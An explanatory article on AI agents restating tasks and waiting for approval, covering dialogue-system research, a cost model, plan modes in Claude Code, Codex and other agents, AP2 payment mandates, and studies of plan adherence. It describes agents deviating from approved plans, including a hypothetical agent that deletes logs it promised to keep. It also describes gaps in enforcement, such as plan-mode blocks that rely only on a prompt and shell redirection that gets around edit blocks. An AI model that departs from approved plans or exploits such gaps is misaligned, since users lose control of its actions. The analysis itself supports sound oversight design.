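# AI agents reading back their understanding of instructions before acting

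## What an agent's read-back is and what must hold for it to work

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some agents restate a request in their own words and wait for the user to agree before they act. Suppose a user asks a coding agent to "clean up the old logs". The agent answers that it will delete the folder `logs/archive` and asks whether to go ahead. The user replies that the files should be compressed and kept, because an auditor may ask for them in the spring. The agent restates the task as compression, the user agrees, and the agent starts work. The exchange takes about half a minute and prevents the agent from deleting the files.

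A *restatement* is text in which an agent says what it has understood or what it intends to do. It may be a summary of the request, a plan, a specification or a description of a command. A *read-back* is a restatement followed by a wait for the user's confirmation. The wait is essential because it lets the user correct the agent before it acts. An agent that prints "Deleting logs/archive" and immediately deletes the folder has given only a restatement. The best-known read-backs are the plan modes of coding agents, in which the agent may explore but should change nothing until the user approves its written plan.

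We can say what an agent "understood" without taking a view about machine minds. In the example, the agent understood "clean up" as "delete" in the sense that it would have deleted the folder if nobody had stopped it.

Agents also stop to ask users questions that are not read-backs, or are only partly so. A *clarifying question* asks about a missing or ambiguous detail. The agent might have asked how old a log must be to count as old, heard "a month", and then deleted every log older than a month. The answer would have settled that detail without correcting the larger mistake. An agent also asks such questions only when it has registered a doubt, so they don't catch a misunderstanding it is confident about. *Proactive for Uncertainty* (2026) tested a spoken dialogue system that tags the stretches of speech it may have misheard, diagnoses the cause and asks the speaker about them. When the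 system diagnosed the wrong cause, clarification still delivered roughly 60% of the improvement that came with a correct diagnosis. When it tagged nothing in a misheard utterance, it asked nothing, and the utterance went through essentially unchanged. This happened to more than 300 utterances in each run on one noisy test set. Mishearing a word and misreading a task are different errors, but an agent that asks only when in doubt won't ask about either if it is confident. A read-back also covers the parts the agent was sure of, including the one it got wrong in the example.

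A *permission prompt* is a request to allow one particular action, such as running a command. If the agent had asked to run `rm -r logs/archive`, a user who knows that `rm` deletes files would have caught the mistake as well as with a read-back, perhaps better, because the prompt shows the exact command about to run. But it doesn't show the command's purpose. Over a long task, the user may see thirty commands that are each harmless alone and never learn that together they do the wrong job. The two kinds of check overlap when an agent explains a single command in plain words and waits for an answer, which amounts to a read-back of that one step.

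### Earlier read-backs, between people and by machines

People often read things back to one another. The psychologists Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, call the general process *grounding*: speaker and listener work together until both believe that the listener's understanding is "sufficient for current purposes". Each contribution to a conversation has two phases. In the presentation phase, one person says something, and in the acceptance phase, the other gives evidence of having understood it. A speaker has not succeeded in asking a question until the acceptance phase is complete. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She repeats "have a car?" and answers no only after he says "yeah".

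According to Clark and Brennan, people look for positive evidence that they have been understood and do not settle for the absence of a complaint. The kind of evidence depends on what the listener has to get right. When exact wording matters, listeners repeat it. In a study of British directory enquiries that Clark and Brennan cite, callers repeated the telephone number to the operator more than 70% of the time. When listeners need to identify a person or thing, they tend to offer their own description. For example, one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park, and the other asks whether that would be Joe Wright.

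An agent's read-back is more useful when it describes the request in new words, because repeating the request shows only that the agent received it. If an agent asked to clean up the old logs replies "I will clean up the old logs", the user can't tell how it interpreted the request. A reply such as "I will delete the folder `logs/archive`" lets the user spot a misunderstanding and correct it before the agent acts.

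Most human conversation doesn't need an explicit read-back, because the listener's reply shows how they understood the speaker. If they misunderstood a question, the speaker can correct them in a few words. An agent's next turn, however, may be an action such as deleting files. By the time the user can infer the misunderstanding from the result, fixing it means finding a backup. A read-back before the action gives the user a chance to correct the agent first.

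The same account suggests why the extra step might go wrong. Clark and Brennan hold that people try to keep their joint effort low, with the speaker planning and producing an utterance and the listener taking it in and understanding it. Between two people, the effort of speaking discourages long restatements. A language model can produce a two-page plan in seconds, so nearly all the effort falls on the user who has to read it, and little in the agent's own situation keeps the plan short.

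A user's "yes" to a read-back may not mean that they checked it. In conversation, a listener who says "uh huh" passes up a chance to start a repair, which implies that they have followed. Clicking an approval button implies about as much, but the agent can't tell from the click whether the user read every line or none, and it has no other evidence.

Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to let people query databases in ordinary English. *Natural Language Data Interfaces* (Koutrika, 2024) recounts that Edgar Codd, who devised the relational database, wanted casual users to be able to ask questions in their own language and worked on a prototype, Rendezvous, through the 1970s. *Problems in Natural-Language Interface to DSMS with Examples from EUFID* (Templeton and Burger) traces the system to a 1974 publication by Codd and describes its central feature. Rendezvous discussed the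 question with the user and passed the formal query to the database only when the user was satisfied with the machine's interpretation. This was a full read-back because the system waited for the user's approval before acting. *RENDEZVOUS Version 1* (Codd, Arnold and colleagues, 1978) presented an experimental version, also for casual users.

Such caution is needed because a system that misreads a question can still answer it. Koutrika gives the example "Find all German movie directors", which can mean directors from Germany or directors of German films. Either reading produces a plausible list of names. Androutsopoulos, Ritchie and Thanisch (1995), in *Natural Language Interfaces to Databases*, point out that a user may find it hard to see that the system has answered a different question. An agent's finished work can mislead in the same way, and there is more of it to check.

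Spoken dialogue systems misheard callers so often that confirmation became routine. Their designers distinguished *explicit confirmation*, in which the system asks whether it has understood correctly, from *implicit confirmation*, in which it includes what it has understood in its next question and continues unless the caller objects. Only explicit confirmation is a read-back by the definition above, because implicit confirmation restates the system's understanding without properly waiting for a reply.

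In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino compared the explicit and implicit versions in 1993 on a telephone service for Italian train times. In the explicit example, a caller asks to go from Torino to Milano, and the system mishears Torino as Trento and asks whether the caller wants to go from Trento to Milano, yes or no. When the caller says no, the system checks the cities one at a time. In the implicit example, the system mishears Milano as Merano and asks what time the caller wants to leave from Merano to Roma. The caller has to spot the wrong city inside a question about the time. The caller in the example does, but the system now treats the arrival city, which the caller has not mentioned again, as confirmed.

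Twenty people who had never used a computerised telephone service tried both versions, and so did fifteen members of the laboratory's staff.

| Callers | Confirmation | Successful calls | Average turns | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | explicit | 77.6% | 20 | 5 min 15 s |
| Novices | implicit | 51.0% | 11 | 3 min 20 s |
| Staff | explicit | 96.6% | 21 | 5 min 9 s |
| Staff | implicit | 83.3% | 11 | 2 min 59 s |

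The version with explicit confirmation was clearly more successful, but the two versions also differed in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap in success or call length came from confirmation style. The explicit version made more use of spelling and single-word answers, which the recogniser handled better. It also kept the call going when recognition ran into trouble, whereas the implicit version eventually referred the caller to a human operator. Some of the explicit version's extra minutes went on information about train services that the implicit version did not offer.

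Dividing the average call length by the success rate gives the minutes spent per successful call. Taken at face value, the figures come to about 6.8 minutes for novices with explicit confirmation and 6.5 with implicit, and for staff about 5.3 with explicit and 3.6 with implicit. If a failed call only means calling again, explicit confirmation saved novices no time and made staff take longer. It becomes worthwhile when a failure does more harm than that, for instance when the caller goes to the station at the wrong hour. Later designers drew much the same conclusion and let systems choose the style case by case, with explicit questions when speech recognition was uncertain or a mistake would be serious, as when booking a flight or moving money.

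### Two separate failures

Besides mishearing a detail such as a city, an agent can show its misunderstanding in the read-back and the user can miss it. For example, an agent might write that it will delete `logs/archive`, which the user wants to keep. The user has a meeting in four minutes, sees the word "logs", and types "yes", even though the read-back contained everything needed to prevent the loss.

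In the other kind of failure, the restatement shows that the agent understood the instruction, but the agent then does something else. For example, it writes that it will compress the files and keep them, and the user checks this and agrees. Halfway through, the disk fills up, the compression command fails, and the agent deletes the originals to make room.

Careful reading can't catch this second failure, because the text of the read-back contains no error. The read-back may even leave the user worse off than if the agent had simply started work. Checking and approving a plan gives the user a reason to stop watching that they would not otherwise have, and that reason seems stronger when the plan is better. Whether users do relax in this way is an empirical question.

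The two failures call for different evidence and different remedies. An experiment in which users find nine out of ten planted errors in a plan doesn't show whether agents keep to plans, and a study of agents that do keep to them doesn't show whether anybody read the plans. Shorter or plainer restatements may help with the reading, but they don't protect the audit files when the disk fills up. Protecting those files requires a check on the agent's actions, such as a rule that blocks deletion outside an approved folder.

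Some old database interfaces made the read-back more likely to match the action by generating it from the query itself. Androutsopoulos and colleagues describe one called TQA, which translated its SQL query back into English for the user to check. If the translation worked properly, a user who found the English correct could assume the query was correct too. Language-model agents usually write the restatement first and then generate their commands one by one. The approved text is only one influence on those commands, alongside file contents, error messages and whatever else the agent encounters, so nothing guarantees that they will match it. An agent could restate a finished script as TQA did, but in a fifty-step task where most steps depend on earlier results, no finished script exists when the user has to decide.

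### What a read-back is worth

A simple model helps to show how much has to go right. It is illustrative only, and its numbers are invented:

**net value = p × r × n × f × L − c**

- *p* is the chance that the agent has misunderstood the request.
- *r* is the chance that, if so, the restatement reveals it.
- *n* is the chance that the user then notices.
- *f* is the chance that the agent follows the user's correction.
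- *L* is the loss avoided, in minutes of the user's time.
- *c* is the cost of reading and waiting, also in minutes.

The four chances multiply because each step depends on the one before. A user cannot notice a misunderstanding if the restatement is too vague to show it, and a correction does not help if the agent ignores it. The burden *c* is not part of the product because it falls on the user with every request, including those the agent understood.

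With *p* = 0.10, *r* = 0.7, *n* = 0.5, *f* = 0.8, *L* = 120 minutes and *c* = 2 minutes, the agent misunderstands 100 out of a thousand requests. The restatement shows the mistake in 70 of these, the user sees it in 35, and the agent acts on the correction in 28. Those 28 corrections save 3,360 minutes, and the thousand read-backs take 2,000. The net gain is about 1.4 minutes per request, which is not large for a procedure in which every step works at least half the time.

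If the user skims and *n* falls to 0.2, with nothing else changed, a thousand read-backs lead to only about 11 successful corrections. The saving drops to 1,344 minutes, and each read-back loses about 0.7 minutes on average. With the other values fixed, the break-even point is *n* ≈ 0.30, so a user who notices less than about 30% of the visible mistakes would save time by letting the agent start without a read-back.

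That verdict is a little unfair to skimmers, since reading less also takes less time. If a skim takes 20 seconds in all, the same *n* of 0.2 gives a net gain of about one minute, not far short of the careful reader's. The bad case is a long wait for a long plan that the user barely looks at. The model also implies that the same reading habit can be worthwhile on one task and wasteful on the next. If a misunderstanding would destroy a week of work, say 2,400 minutes, even a skimmer with *n* = 0.2 who spends two minutes on the read-back gains about 25 minutes per request. If the user could undo the damage in ten minutes, even a perfect reader with *n* = 1 would lose time.

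The formula leaves out several effects, most of which count against read-backs. A user may edit a good plan and make it worse. A user may also raise a *false alarm*, reporting an error in a text that has none, which takes at least the time of another round and sometimes introduces the mistake the user feared. Both can happen only when the agent has understood correctly, which is nine requests in ten when *p* is 0.10, so even a low rate of either could cancel the gain in the first example. The formula also leaves out a benefit, because users sometimes discover from a plan that they asked for the wrong thing.

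The largest omission is the second failure, in which the agent departs from a plan it had understood correctly. The factor *f* does not cover this, because *f* concerns only requests that the user had to correct. Departures would cancel out if they were as frequent and lost as much time with a read-back as without one, but they do not cancel out if approving a plan changes how closely the user watches afterwards. Suppose the agent departs from a correctly understood plan in 5% of tasks, each departure the user fails to stop loses 120 minutes, and having approved the plan makes the user 25 percentage points less likely to stop it. The read-back then loses an average of 1.5 minutes per request through missed departures, slightly more than the whole gain in the first example. Approval could also make the user more likely to stop a departure, because an approved plan gives the user something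 to compare the work against.

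## How current agents present a plan and wait for approval

Several coding agents now have a plan mode, which serves as a built-in read-back. Their makers document what the user sees, what approval triggers and what the agent can't do before then. This section covers Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic, in detail because an outside programmer has also examined its plan mode and found less enforcement than Anthropic now describes.

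### Claude Code from request to approval

Every Claude Code session runs in a permission mode, which sets what the agent may do without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation of November 2026, a user can enter one of these, plan mode, by pressing Shift+Tab until the status bar shows it, typing `/plan` before a request, or starting the session in it. The agent can also enter plan mode itself. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, which lists the operations the model can call, known as tools, the agent doesn't need the user's permission to enter plan mode but does need it to leave with a plan. The read-back takes place when the agent asks for that permission.

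The agent first reads files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system, to learn how the project works. Shell commands are hard to police because the shell can delete a folder as well as list it. Where Claude Code's *auto mode* is available, a second model, the classifier, reviews these commands by default and allows or blocks them. Where auto mode isn't available, Claude Code asks the user before running any command outside a built-in read-only set.

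The agent may also ask the user multiple-choice questions as it works. According to Anthropic, these stay open until the user answers, unless the user has set a limit of one, five or ten minutes, after which the agent continues without an answer. The limit does not apply to requests to approve a plan, which stay open while the user is away.

The agent writes its plan in a Markdown file, which is plain text with simple formatting marks. Claude Code then shows the plan to the user, who can approve it and let the agent continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit separately, or keep planning and tell the agent what to change. The user can also press Ctrl+G to edit the plan directly in a text editor.

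Shift+Tab moves the user in and out of plan mode, but if the approval prompt is open, it approves the plan. Anthropic advises users who want to leave plan mode at that point to press Esc first. Some users may therefore approve a plan by accident when they meant to leave plan mode.

One keystroke at the approval prompt also both approves the plan and sets how closely anyone will supervise the work that follows. The agent in the earlier example promised to compress the old logs and keep them. If auto mode isn't available, the quickest way to approve that plan is "auto-accept edits". Anthropic lists the deletion command `rm` among the commands that this setting runs without asking inside the user's working directory. If the disk then filled up and the agent deleted the original logs, a user who had picked this setting would probably see no prompt.

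In auto mode the deletion would go to the classifier, where two default rules conflict. One blocks the irreversible destruction of files that existed before the session, and the other allows local file operations in the working directory. It is hard to predict from the documentation which rule would apply. If the user started the session with *bypass permissions* on, a setting that removes nearly all prompts, the quickest way to approve the plan returns the agent to that setting.

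The classifier in auto mode is meant to stop actions that go beyond the user's request, aim at unfamiliar systems or seem to follow hostile text the agent has read. Anthropic does not say that it compares the agent's actions with the approved plan. It does enforce limits that the user states in conversation. If the user writes "don't push", the classifier blocks pushes (uploads of code to a shared repository) until the user lifts the ban. But it looks for that message in the transcript each time, and the message can be lost when Claude Code condenses a long conversation. For a hard guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which blocks matching actions in every mode. A deny rule would also be safer for a user who needs a correction to a plan to hold.

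### What the software blocks and what a prompt only requests

In December 2025 the programmer Armin Ronacher examined Claude Code's plan mode, which he had not been using. In *What Actually Is Claude Code’s Plan Mode?*, Ronacher (2025) reports that he had expected the agent's tools to become read-only. The file-editing tools were still present, however, and the agent apparently used one of them to write the plan. The only enforcement he could find was text that Claude Code added to the conversation, telling the model to edit nothing except the plan file, with reminders at intervals.

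*Claude Code Tools* (2025), a list from about a week earlier, fits his account. Its 18 entries include both the editing tools and the tools for entering and leaving plan mode.

The instructions that Ronacher found also shape what the user reads. They take the model through four phases: understanding the request by reading code and asking questions, designing an approach, checking the design against the original request, and writing the final plan. The plan should be "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively" and contain only the recommended approach. Leaving out the alternatives keeps the plan short, but it can remove a useful clue. A user who reads "delete `logs/archive` (alternative: compress it)" is more likely to remember the auditor than one who reads only "delete `logs/archive`".

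Even when a tool is on the list, software between the model and the disk can refuse the model's call to it. Anthropic now states in its documentation that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves the plan. The one exception is an interactive terminal session with bypass permissions available, where Claude Code doesn't enforce plan mode's blocks. The model is still instructed to plan without editing, but if it attempts an edit or a command anyway, the action goes through without a prompt, except for a few safeguards such as a prompt before the agent deletes the user's home directory.

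Bypass permissions can count as "available" without being switched on. One way of launching Claude Code only adds it to the modes that the user can reach with Shift+Tab, and this is enough to remove the blocks. The blocks remain in VS Code extension sessions and in runs without an interactive terminal.

Ronacher normally gives the agent every permission, so he may have examined the exceptional case. He doesn't say which settings he used, and Anthropic may have changed the software in the following eleven months. But the current documentation confirms part of his finding, that for people who give the agent every permission, plan mode in the terminal depends almost entirely on the model obeying a prompt.

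Anthropic's shorter descriptions omit this exception. The summary table in *Choose a permission mode*, from September 2026, says that Claude Code blocks edits until the user approves a plan, although the document gives the exception elsewhere. *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, also says that Claude cannot edit files until the engineer accepts. A team that learned about plan mode from the lesson would have no reason to check how its members start their sessions.

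Other makers differ in how far they block the agent from making changes during planning, rather than just asking it not to. The software company Posit acknowledges that in its plan mode the assistant can still edit files and run code, but is told to avoid doing so unless necessary. Gemini CLI, Google's agent for the terminal, is stricter. Its plan mode restricts the agent to a subset of its tools, according to Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin (2026) in *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI*.

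xAI's *Plan Mode*, from July 2026, is the most candid about the gaps. xAI's coding agent rejects edits to anything but the plan file, and it does so even when the user has told it to approve everything, which is where Claude Code's terminal version gives way. But the shell stays open, so a command can still write to a file by redirecting its output there. Nor does the block on edits extend to *subagents*, the helper agents that the main agent starts. A user who reads "plan mode" as "nothing will change until I agree" would be wrong on both counts.

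OpenAI instructs its coding agent, Codex, to change nothing while in plan mode. But OpenAI's March 2026 documentation directs users who want to plan without making changes to a separate `/permissions` command, which switches the agent to read-only. If a user types only `/plan`, the agent may still be able to make changes despite being told not to.

### What other agents show and what counts as a yes

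OpenAI's *Slash commands in Codex CLI* describes `/plan`, which has Codex propose a plan before it starts work. According to Cursor's *Plan Mode*, the agent in the Cursor code editor asks questions and researches the code before writing its plan. Google's Jules works on a copy of the user's code in a virtual machine, and Google's *Reviewing plans & giving feedback* explains how users approve its plans. The table has two rows for Cognition's agent, Devin, because *Interactive Planning*, as it stood in July 2026, and Cognition's December guide to the desktop version describe different arrangements.

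| Agent | What the user sees | How the user can change it | If the user does nothing | What follows approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | A written plan | Edit the file or reply | The agent waits | The permission mode the user chose |
| Codex | A detailed implementation plan | Reply in the chat | No timer documented | Whatever the separate permission settings allow |
| Cursor | A plan based on research and the user's answers | Edit the file or reply | Building starts on a click | If the result is wrong, the user reverts it and refines the plan |
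| Jules | A description, expandable steps and any assumptions | Reply in the chat | Jules approves its own plan after a delay if the user navigates away | Jules writes the code; the user can still comment |
| Devin, July 2026 | Relevant files, findings, questions, and a plan that often cites code | Reply with changes | Devin proceeds after thirty seconds by default | Devin works autonomously |
| Devin desktop, December 2026 | Steps in a file, after questions and options | Edit the file or reply | The agent asks to start; the user can also click "Implement" | Edits run automatically; most shell commands still prompt |

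No agent in the table has a documented mechanism for comparing its later actions with the plan. Permission settings limit the kinds of action an agent can take, but a permitted action may still not be part of the plan. When Cursor's agent builds the wrong thing, Cursor recommends undoing the changes, making the plan more specific and running it again. This is sensible if the plan was vague but may not help if the agent departed from a clear plan, and Cursor's advice doesn't include a way to tell which happened.

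A plan presented for approval needs to be short enough for the user to check and detailed enough for the model to carry out. OpenAI's instructions favor detail. In *plan prompt (#9975)*, a revision to Codex's source code, OpenAI asks for a plan that is very detailed about both the intention and the implementation. In another revision, OpenAI calls for a "decision complete" plan, meaning that whoever implements it has no decisions left to make. Such detail should make the model less likely to go wrong, but it also gives the user more to read, so they may miss an error.

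OpenAI proposed another change to try to serve both readers. Codex would first show a summary of three to five bullet points with a single option, "Approve", and write the long plan only after the user agreed. A user who wanted something different would choose "None of the above" and explain. The long plan would have to contain a summary consistent with the approved one. For the log-cleaning task, "Delete `logs/archive`" would be much easier to notice among five bullets than among sixty lines. Still, the user would have checked only the bullets when Codex wrote the rest, and the same model would have to keep the two consistent.

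Many of Devin's plans cite passages of code, which the user can click to open and check whether Devin has found the right part of the project. Cognition warns that the quick initial search uses an index of the project's main branch and may miss very recent changes, though Devin can look further later in planning. Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, has a plan mode for people who may never see code. Its plans usually include the goal, the steps, a preview of which pages will change, and risks or points for the user to confirm. Stating the goal gives the user a chance to spot a misunderstanding they could miss if the steps look sensible.

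How a user changes the plan may affect whether the correction survives. The agent can misunderstand a correction typed in the chat, just as it can misunderstand the original request. Editing the plan file avoids that. When Ronacher looked at Claude Code, the tool that ended planning read the plan from disk, so the user's edits should reach the agent as written. The earlier conversation, including the agent's original idea, normally stays in the agent's context too. An optional Claude Code setting lets users clear that conversation when they approve the plan, which removes the original idea but also anything useful that nobody wrote into the plan.

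Devin's thirty-second delay is hard to reconcile with a read-back. At an ordinary reading speed of about four words a second, a user who is already looking at the screen can read 120 words in that time. A user who is away for the whole delay approves the plan without seeing it. This is close to the implicit confirmation of older dialogue systems. Users could select "Wait for my approval" for a complex task or change the default. By 18 November 2026, Cognition had replaced the page describing the delay with a general introduction to Devin, so the delay may no longer apply.

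Jules has a similar timer. Google doesn't give its length, and presents it as a convenience that saves the user from having to "babysit". There is a reasonable case for the timer because Jules works on a copy, so a mistaken plan will often waste only a run and some reviewing time. *L* in the earlier formula is therefore small, and making the user wait around for each plan could lose more time than it saves. The case is weaker for an agent that acts directly on a user's only copy of something.

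An approval prompt can appear when there is no plan. An early form of Codex's plan mode treated any ordinary message at the end of the model's turn as a plan, and could show "Implement this plan?" too soon. Cunningham's *Plan mode* describes a change after which the question appears only when the model has marked something as a proposed plan. xAI's agent opens its approval screen even if the plan is empty.

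### Specifications approved in stages

Some teams ask for more than one approval. In the workflow that Anthropic teaches, engineers write down the intention and agree on a specification before anyone opens plan mode. They then give Claude Code both documents and ask for a plan that names the files to change, the order of work and the tests that will verify the result. Anthropic suggests asking which step is riskiest and which options Claude rejected. The team stores the plan as `plan.md` only when an engineer who had never seen the conversation could implement it. A later review compares the finished code with the plan.

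The lesson's sample plan is for adding a page to an insurance website where customers can see the status of their claims. It lists three files and three steps. Under risks, it includes the fact that an existing system accepts only 50 requests a second, so the new page must store recent answers. Under proof, it lists a test covering the four states a claim can be in. A reviewer could check the finished code against nearly every line of the plan.

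Staging lets the user settle the purpose of the work before considering how to do it. Suppose the specification for the log task says old logs must remain available to auditors. A plan to delete `logs/archive` then contradicts a document the user has already approved, and a colleague or a second model could notice the conflict even if the user had forgotten about the audit. If the agent presented only a plan, there would be nothing to check it against except the user's memory.

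One drawback is that each approval makes an error in the specification less likely to be questioned. If the specification calls for freeing disk space but doesn't mention that auditors need a folder, a plan to delete that folder follows it faithfully. A second approval from the same user isn't an independent check, since someone who overlooked the audit the first time may well overlook it again. Each stage also adds reading time.

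Anthropic's workflow includes a check on the agent after approval, which the plan modes in the table lack, but one of its instructions could weaken that check. When the implementation departs from the plan, the engineer is supposed to update `plan.md` in the same commit (recorded set of changes). This keeps the plan accurate for later readers, but comparing it with the code will no longer reveal the departure. To find the departure, the reviewer has to look at the plan's history, which the workflow preserves along with a record of who accepted the plan.

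### Descriptions shown beside a command

An agent can describe a single command in a few words when it asks for permission. Background commands in Claude Code carry such a description, and Anthropic's documentation shows it in the notice that appears when Claude Code stops a command for running too long.

When an agent asks permission to run a command, a description of the command is most helpful to users who can't read the command itself, but those users also can't check whether the description is accurate. Suppose a user asks an agent to clean up old logs, and the agent proposes `rm -r logs/archive` with the description "Clean up old logs". A user who doesn't know `rm` sees their own request repeated and approves it. The description "Permanently delete the folder `logs/archive`" would warn them about the deletion.

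The user's approval applies to the command itself, so a mild description doesn't make a dangerous command any safer to approve. The description also doesn't affect whether Claude Code's permission rules block the command, because the rules match the command as written.

For some deletions, Claude Code's warning is more reliable because its own code writes it. The code checks commands that use `rm` or `rmdir`, and if one targets a *critical path*, such as the user's home directory, the prompt shows the danger and the path. The text is derived from the command, much as the old database interface TQA derived its English from the query, so the model can't soften the wording. The coverage is narrow, however. `logs/archive` isn't a critical path, Anthropic acknowledges that the check can miss some commands, and programs other than `rm` can delete files too.

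Codex asks for approval whenever the developer of a user-connected app has labeled an operation as destructive, so the protection depends on the developer applying that label.

### A payment example

When an agent buys something for a user, a court or a card company may have to decide what the user agreed to. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of rules for such purchases, built around *mandates*, which are structured electronic documents that the user signs cryptographically. Any later change to a mandate's contents invalidates the signature.

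AP2's early specification, v0.1, required the agent to repeat back what it thought it was meant to buy if the user was going to be absent at the moment of purchase. The user had to approve this and confirm their identity, for instance with a fingerprint. The signed document, called an Intent Mandate, could include a "Prompt Playback" field with the agent's understanding of the request in natural language. AP2's *Core Concepts* lists the same item among the mandate's contents. The mandate also had more structured entries, such as permitted payment methods, product categories and an expiry time.

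In AP2's example, a user wants two tickets for a July concert in Las Vegas as soon as they go on sale, for at most $1,000 and as close to the main stage as possible. The agent prepares the mandate, the user signs it, and the merchant receives it. The merchant then finds that three kinds of seat would qualify. It can call the user back to choose one, which produces a new signed document for the exact tickets, or it can sell the cheapest seats that meet the criteria. A program can easily check the $1,000 limit, but "as close as possible" is harder to check because it depends on the seating plan and on what else was for sale at that moment. The cheapest qualifying seats are also unlikely to be the closest.

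AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* relies mainly on conditions that software can test. A user who won't be present for the purchase now approves a set of constraints in advance. The agent later assembles a specific purchase and signs it with its own key, and the merchant must evaluate every applicable constraint before completing the sale. Deterministic code must do this checking, without a language model. Anyone who wants a new type of constraint must supply its data format and the procedure for evaluating it. The main specification doesn't mention reading the agent's understanding back to the user in prose, but it leaves the full structure of each mandate to separate documents, which could still include a descriptive field.

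Version 0.2 also keeps the agent out of the approval step. The user approves on a *Trusted Surface*, a screen that must not use a language model. The specification treats the shopping agent as a potential attacker, and this separation makes it much harder for the agent to show the user one purchase and submit another.

Under AP2, someone other than the agent compares a purchase with what the user approved. The plan modes in the table lack this check. If the constraints limit spending to $1,000 and the agent tries to spend $1,200, the sale should fail.

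The agent still writes the constraints after working out what the user wants, and AP2 does not cover how the agent works that out. Suppose the agent confuses the July concert with the same band's August concert and writes the August date into the constraints. If the user signs without noticing, every later check will pass, and the software will enforce the wrong date.

AP2 doesn't settle who pays for such a mistake. The early version describes two kinds of wrong purchase, or "mispicks". In one, the agent picks blue shoes instead of red and the user approves the final cart, so the signed cart is the key evidence. In the other, the agent, acting alone, makes a purchase that violates the signed Intent Mandate, and the evidence is the discrepancy between the two. The wrong concert is neither kind, because the user never saw a final cart and the purchase complied with the mandate. A signature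 on the August date would presumably count against the user.

Even for the listed cases, AP2 specifies the evidence but not the liable party. It presents the list as a guide and leaves the binding rules to each payment network. Version 0.2 also leaves the details of dispute resolution out of scope, though the signed mandates can serve as evidence of what the user saw. Neither version has a rule for a mandate whose prose and machine-checkable limits disagree. If the prose promised seats near the stage but the constraints allowed any seat under $1,000, the merchant's software would accept a seat at the back. The user would then have to argue from the prose, if the mandate contained any.

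### Plans that no person approves

*Introducing the Planning Critic for Auto-Approved Plans* (Google, 2026) describes a second agent that criticises and refines plans that nobody has to approve, before Jules runs any code. Google reports 9.5% fewer task failures as a result, which is a rare published outcome figure for plan review, but it doesn't give the original failure rate. If Jules had been failing at 20 tasks in a hundred, and the figure is a relative reduction, failures would have fallen to about 18.

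A critic of this kind seems better suited to finding plans that won't work than plans that pursue the wrong aim. Unless the request or the project's files mention the auditor, a second agent is no more likely than the first to know about the audit. The user does know about it, but no maker of the agents in the table gives a comparable figure for plans that users review. Their manuals can show that Devin was meant to wait thirty seconds in July 2026, but we would need records of what users and agents did to find out whether anyone read the plan in that time, or whether Devin then kept to it.

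## Agents' actions compared with the plans they declared

An agent's *trajectory* is the recorded sequence of actions it took on a task. Researchers can check whether an agent followed its plan by comparing the plan with the trajectory. This is better evidence than a model's forecast of its own behaviour, or the common assumption among developers that agents keep to their plans. Two groups made this comparison across thousands of runs in 2026. No user read or approved the plans in either study, so the results show only whether agents keep to their plans.

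### Matching declared steps to actions

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. The models were DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B. ALFWorld has 134 household chores in a text simulation, such as cleaning a mug and putting it in the coffee machine. Mind2Web (1,341 tasks) and WebArena (204) involve using websites, and SWE-bench Verified has 500 real issues from open-source software projects for the agent to fix.

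Before starting, the model chose one of four planning modes and wrote a plan in that mode. A *predefined* plan is a fixed list of steps, while a *sequential* plan is one the agent may revise as results come in. A *hierarchical* plan divides the task into subgoals and those into smaller steps. A *search* plan sets out alternative routes to the same goal. The *executor*, the part of the system that carries out the plan, then received the plan as text and worked in a loop called ReAct, in which it chose an action, looked at the result, and chose the next action. The loop did not require the next action to come from the plan. As far as their makers' documentation shows, coding agents treat an approved plan in much the same way.

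Oota and colleagues wrote a rule-based program to compare each plan with the agent's trajectory. It drops any text in the plan that doesn't describe an action and pairs each remaining step with an action in the trajectory, using rules specific to the benchmark. A run passes only if every scorable step has a match and the matches come in the declared order. Extra actions in between are allowed. One plan for the mug told the agent to go to the countertop, take the mug, go to the sink, clean the mug, go to the coffee machine and put the mug in. The agent went to one countertop, found the mug on a second, and did the rest as written, which satisfies the rule. If it had skipped a single step, the run would have failed, the same result as ignoring the whole plan.

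The table shows the share of runs that passed.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

Most runs failed on the first three benchmarks. Oota and colleagues report a range of 22–45% for those three in their abstract, but this leaves out the lowest result, Gemma's 12.1% on SWE-bench Verified. Their prose also gives a range of 66–69% for WebArena, which is higher than the figures in their table support.

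A failed check doesn't always mean that the agent ignored its plan. Sequential plans can by definition be revised, but the program checks the run against the original steps. Search plans can include steps that the agent turns out not to need. One had two routes for throwing away a heated tomato, depending on whether the tomato was in the fridge or on the countertop. An agent that finds it on the countertop has no reason to finish the fridge route, and Oota and colleagues acknowledge that search plans aren't comparable with a single ordered list. Search plans were too rare to affect the totals much, but sequential plans were common.

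People also disagree about what counts as keeping to a plan. Two annotators judged 100 of the ALFWorld runs and gave the same verdict on 71 of them. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance on a scale where 1 is perfect, was only 0.35, which implies they would have agreed on about 55 runs by chance. The program agreed with each annotator about as well as they agreed with each other, so it is no worse a judge than a person. But with agreement this low, a gap of a few percentage points between two models means little.

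### Longer plans

The differences between short and long plans are much too large for that kind of noise to explain. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek's runs passed 73% of the time when the plan had fewer than four steps. The pass rate fell to 39% with four or five steps, 31% with six or seven, 10% with eight to ten, and 6% with more than ten.

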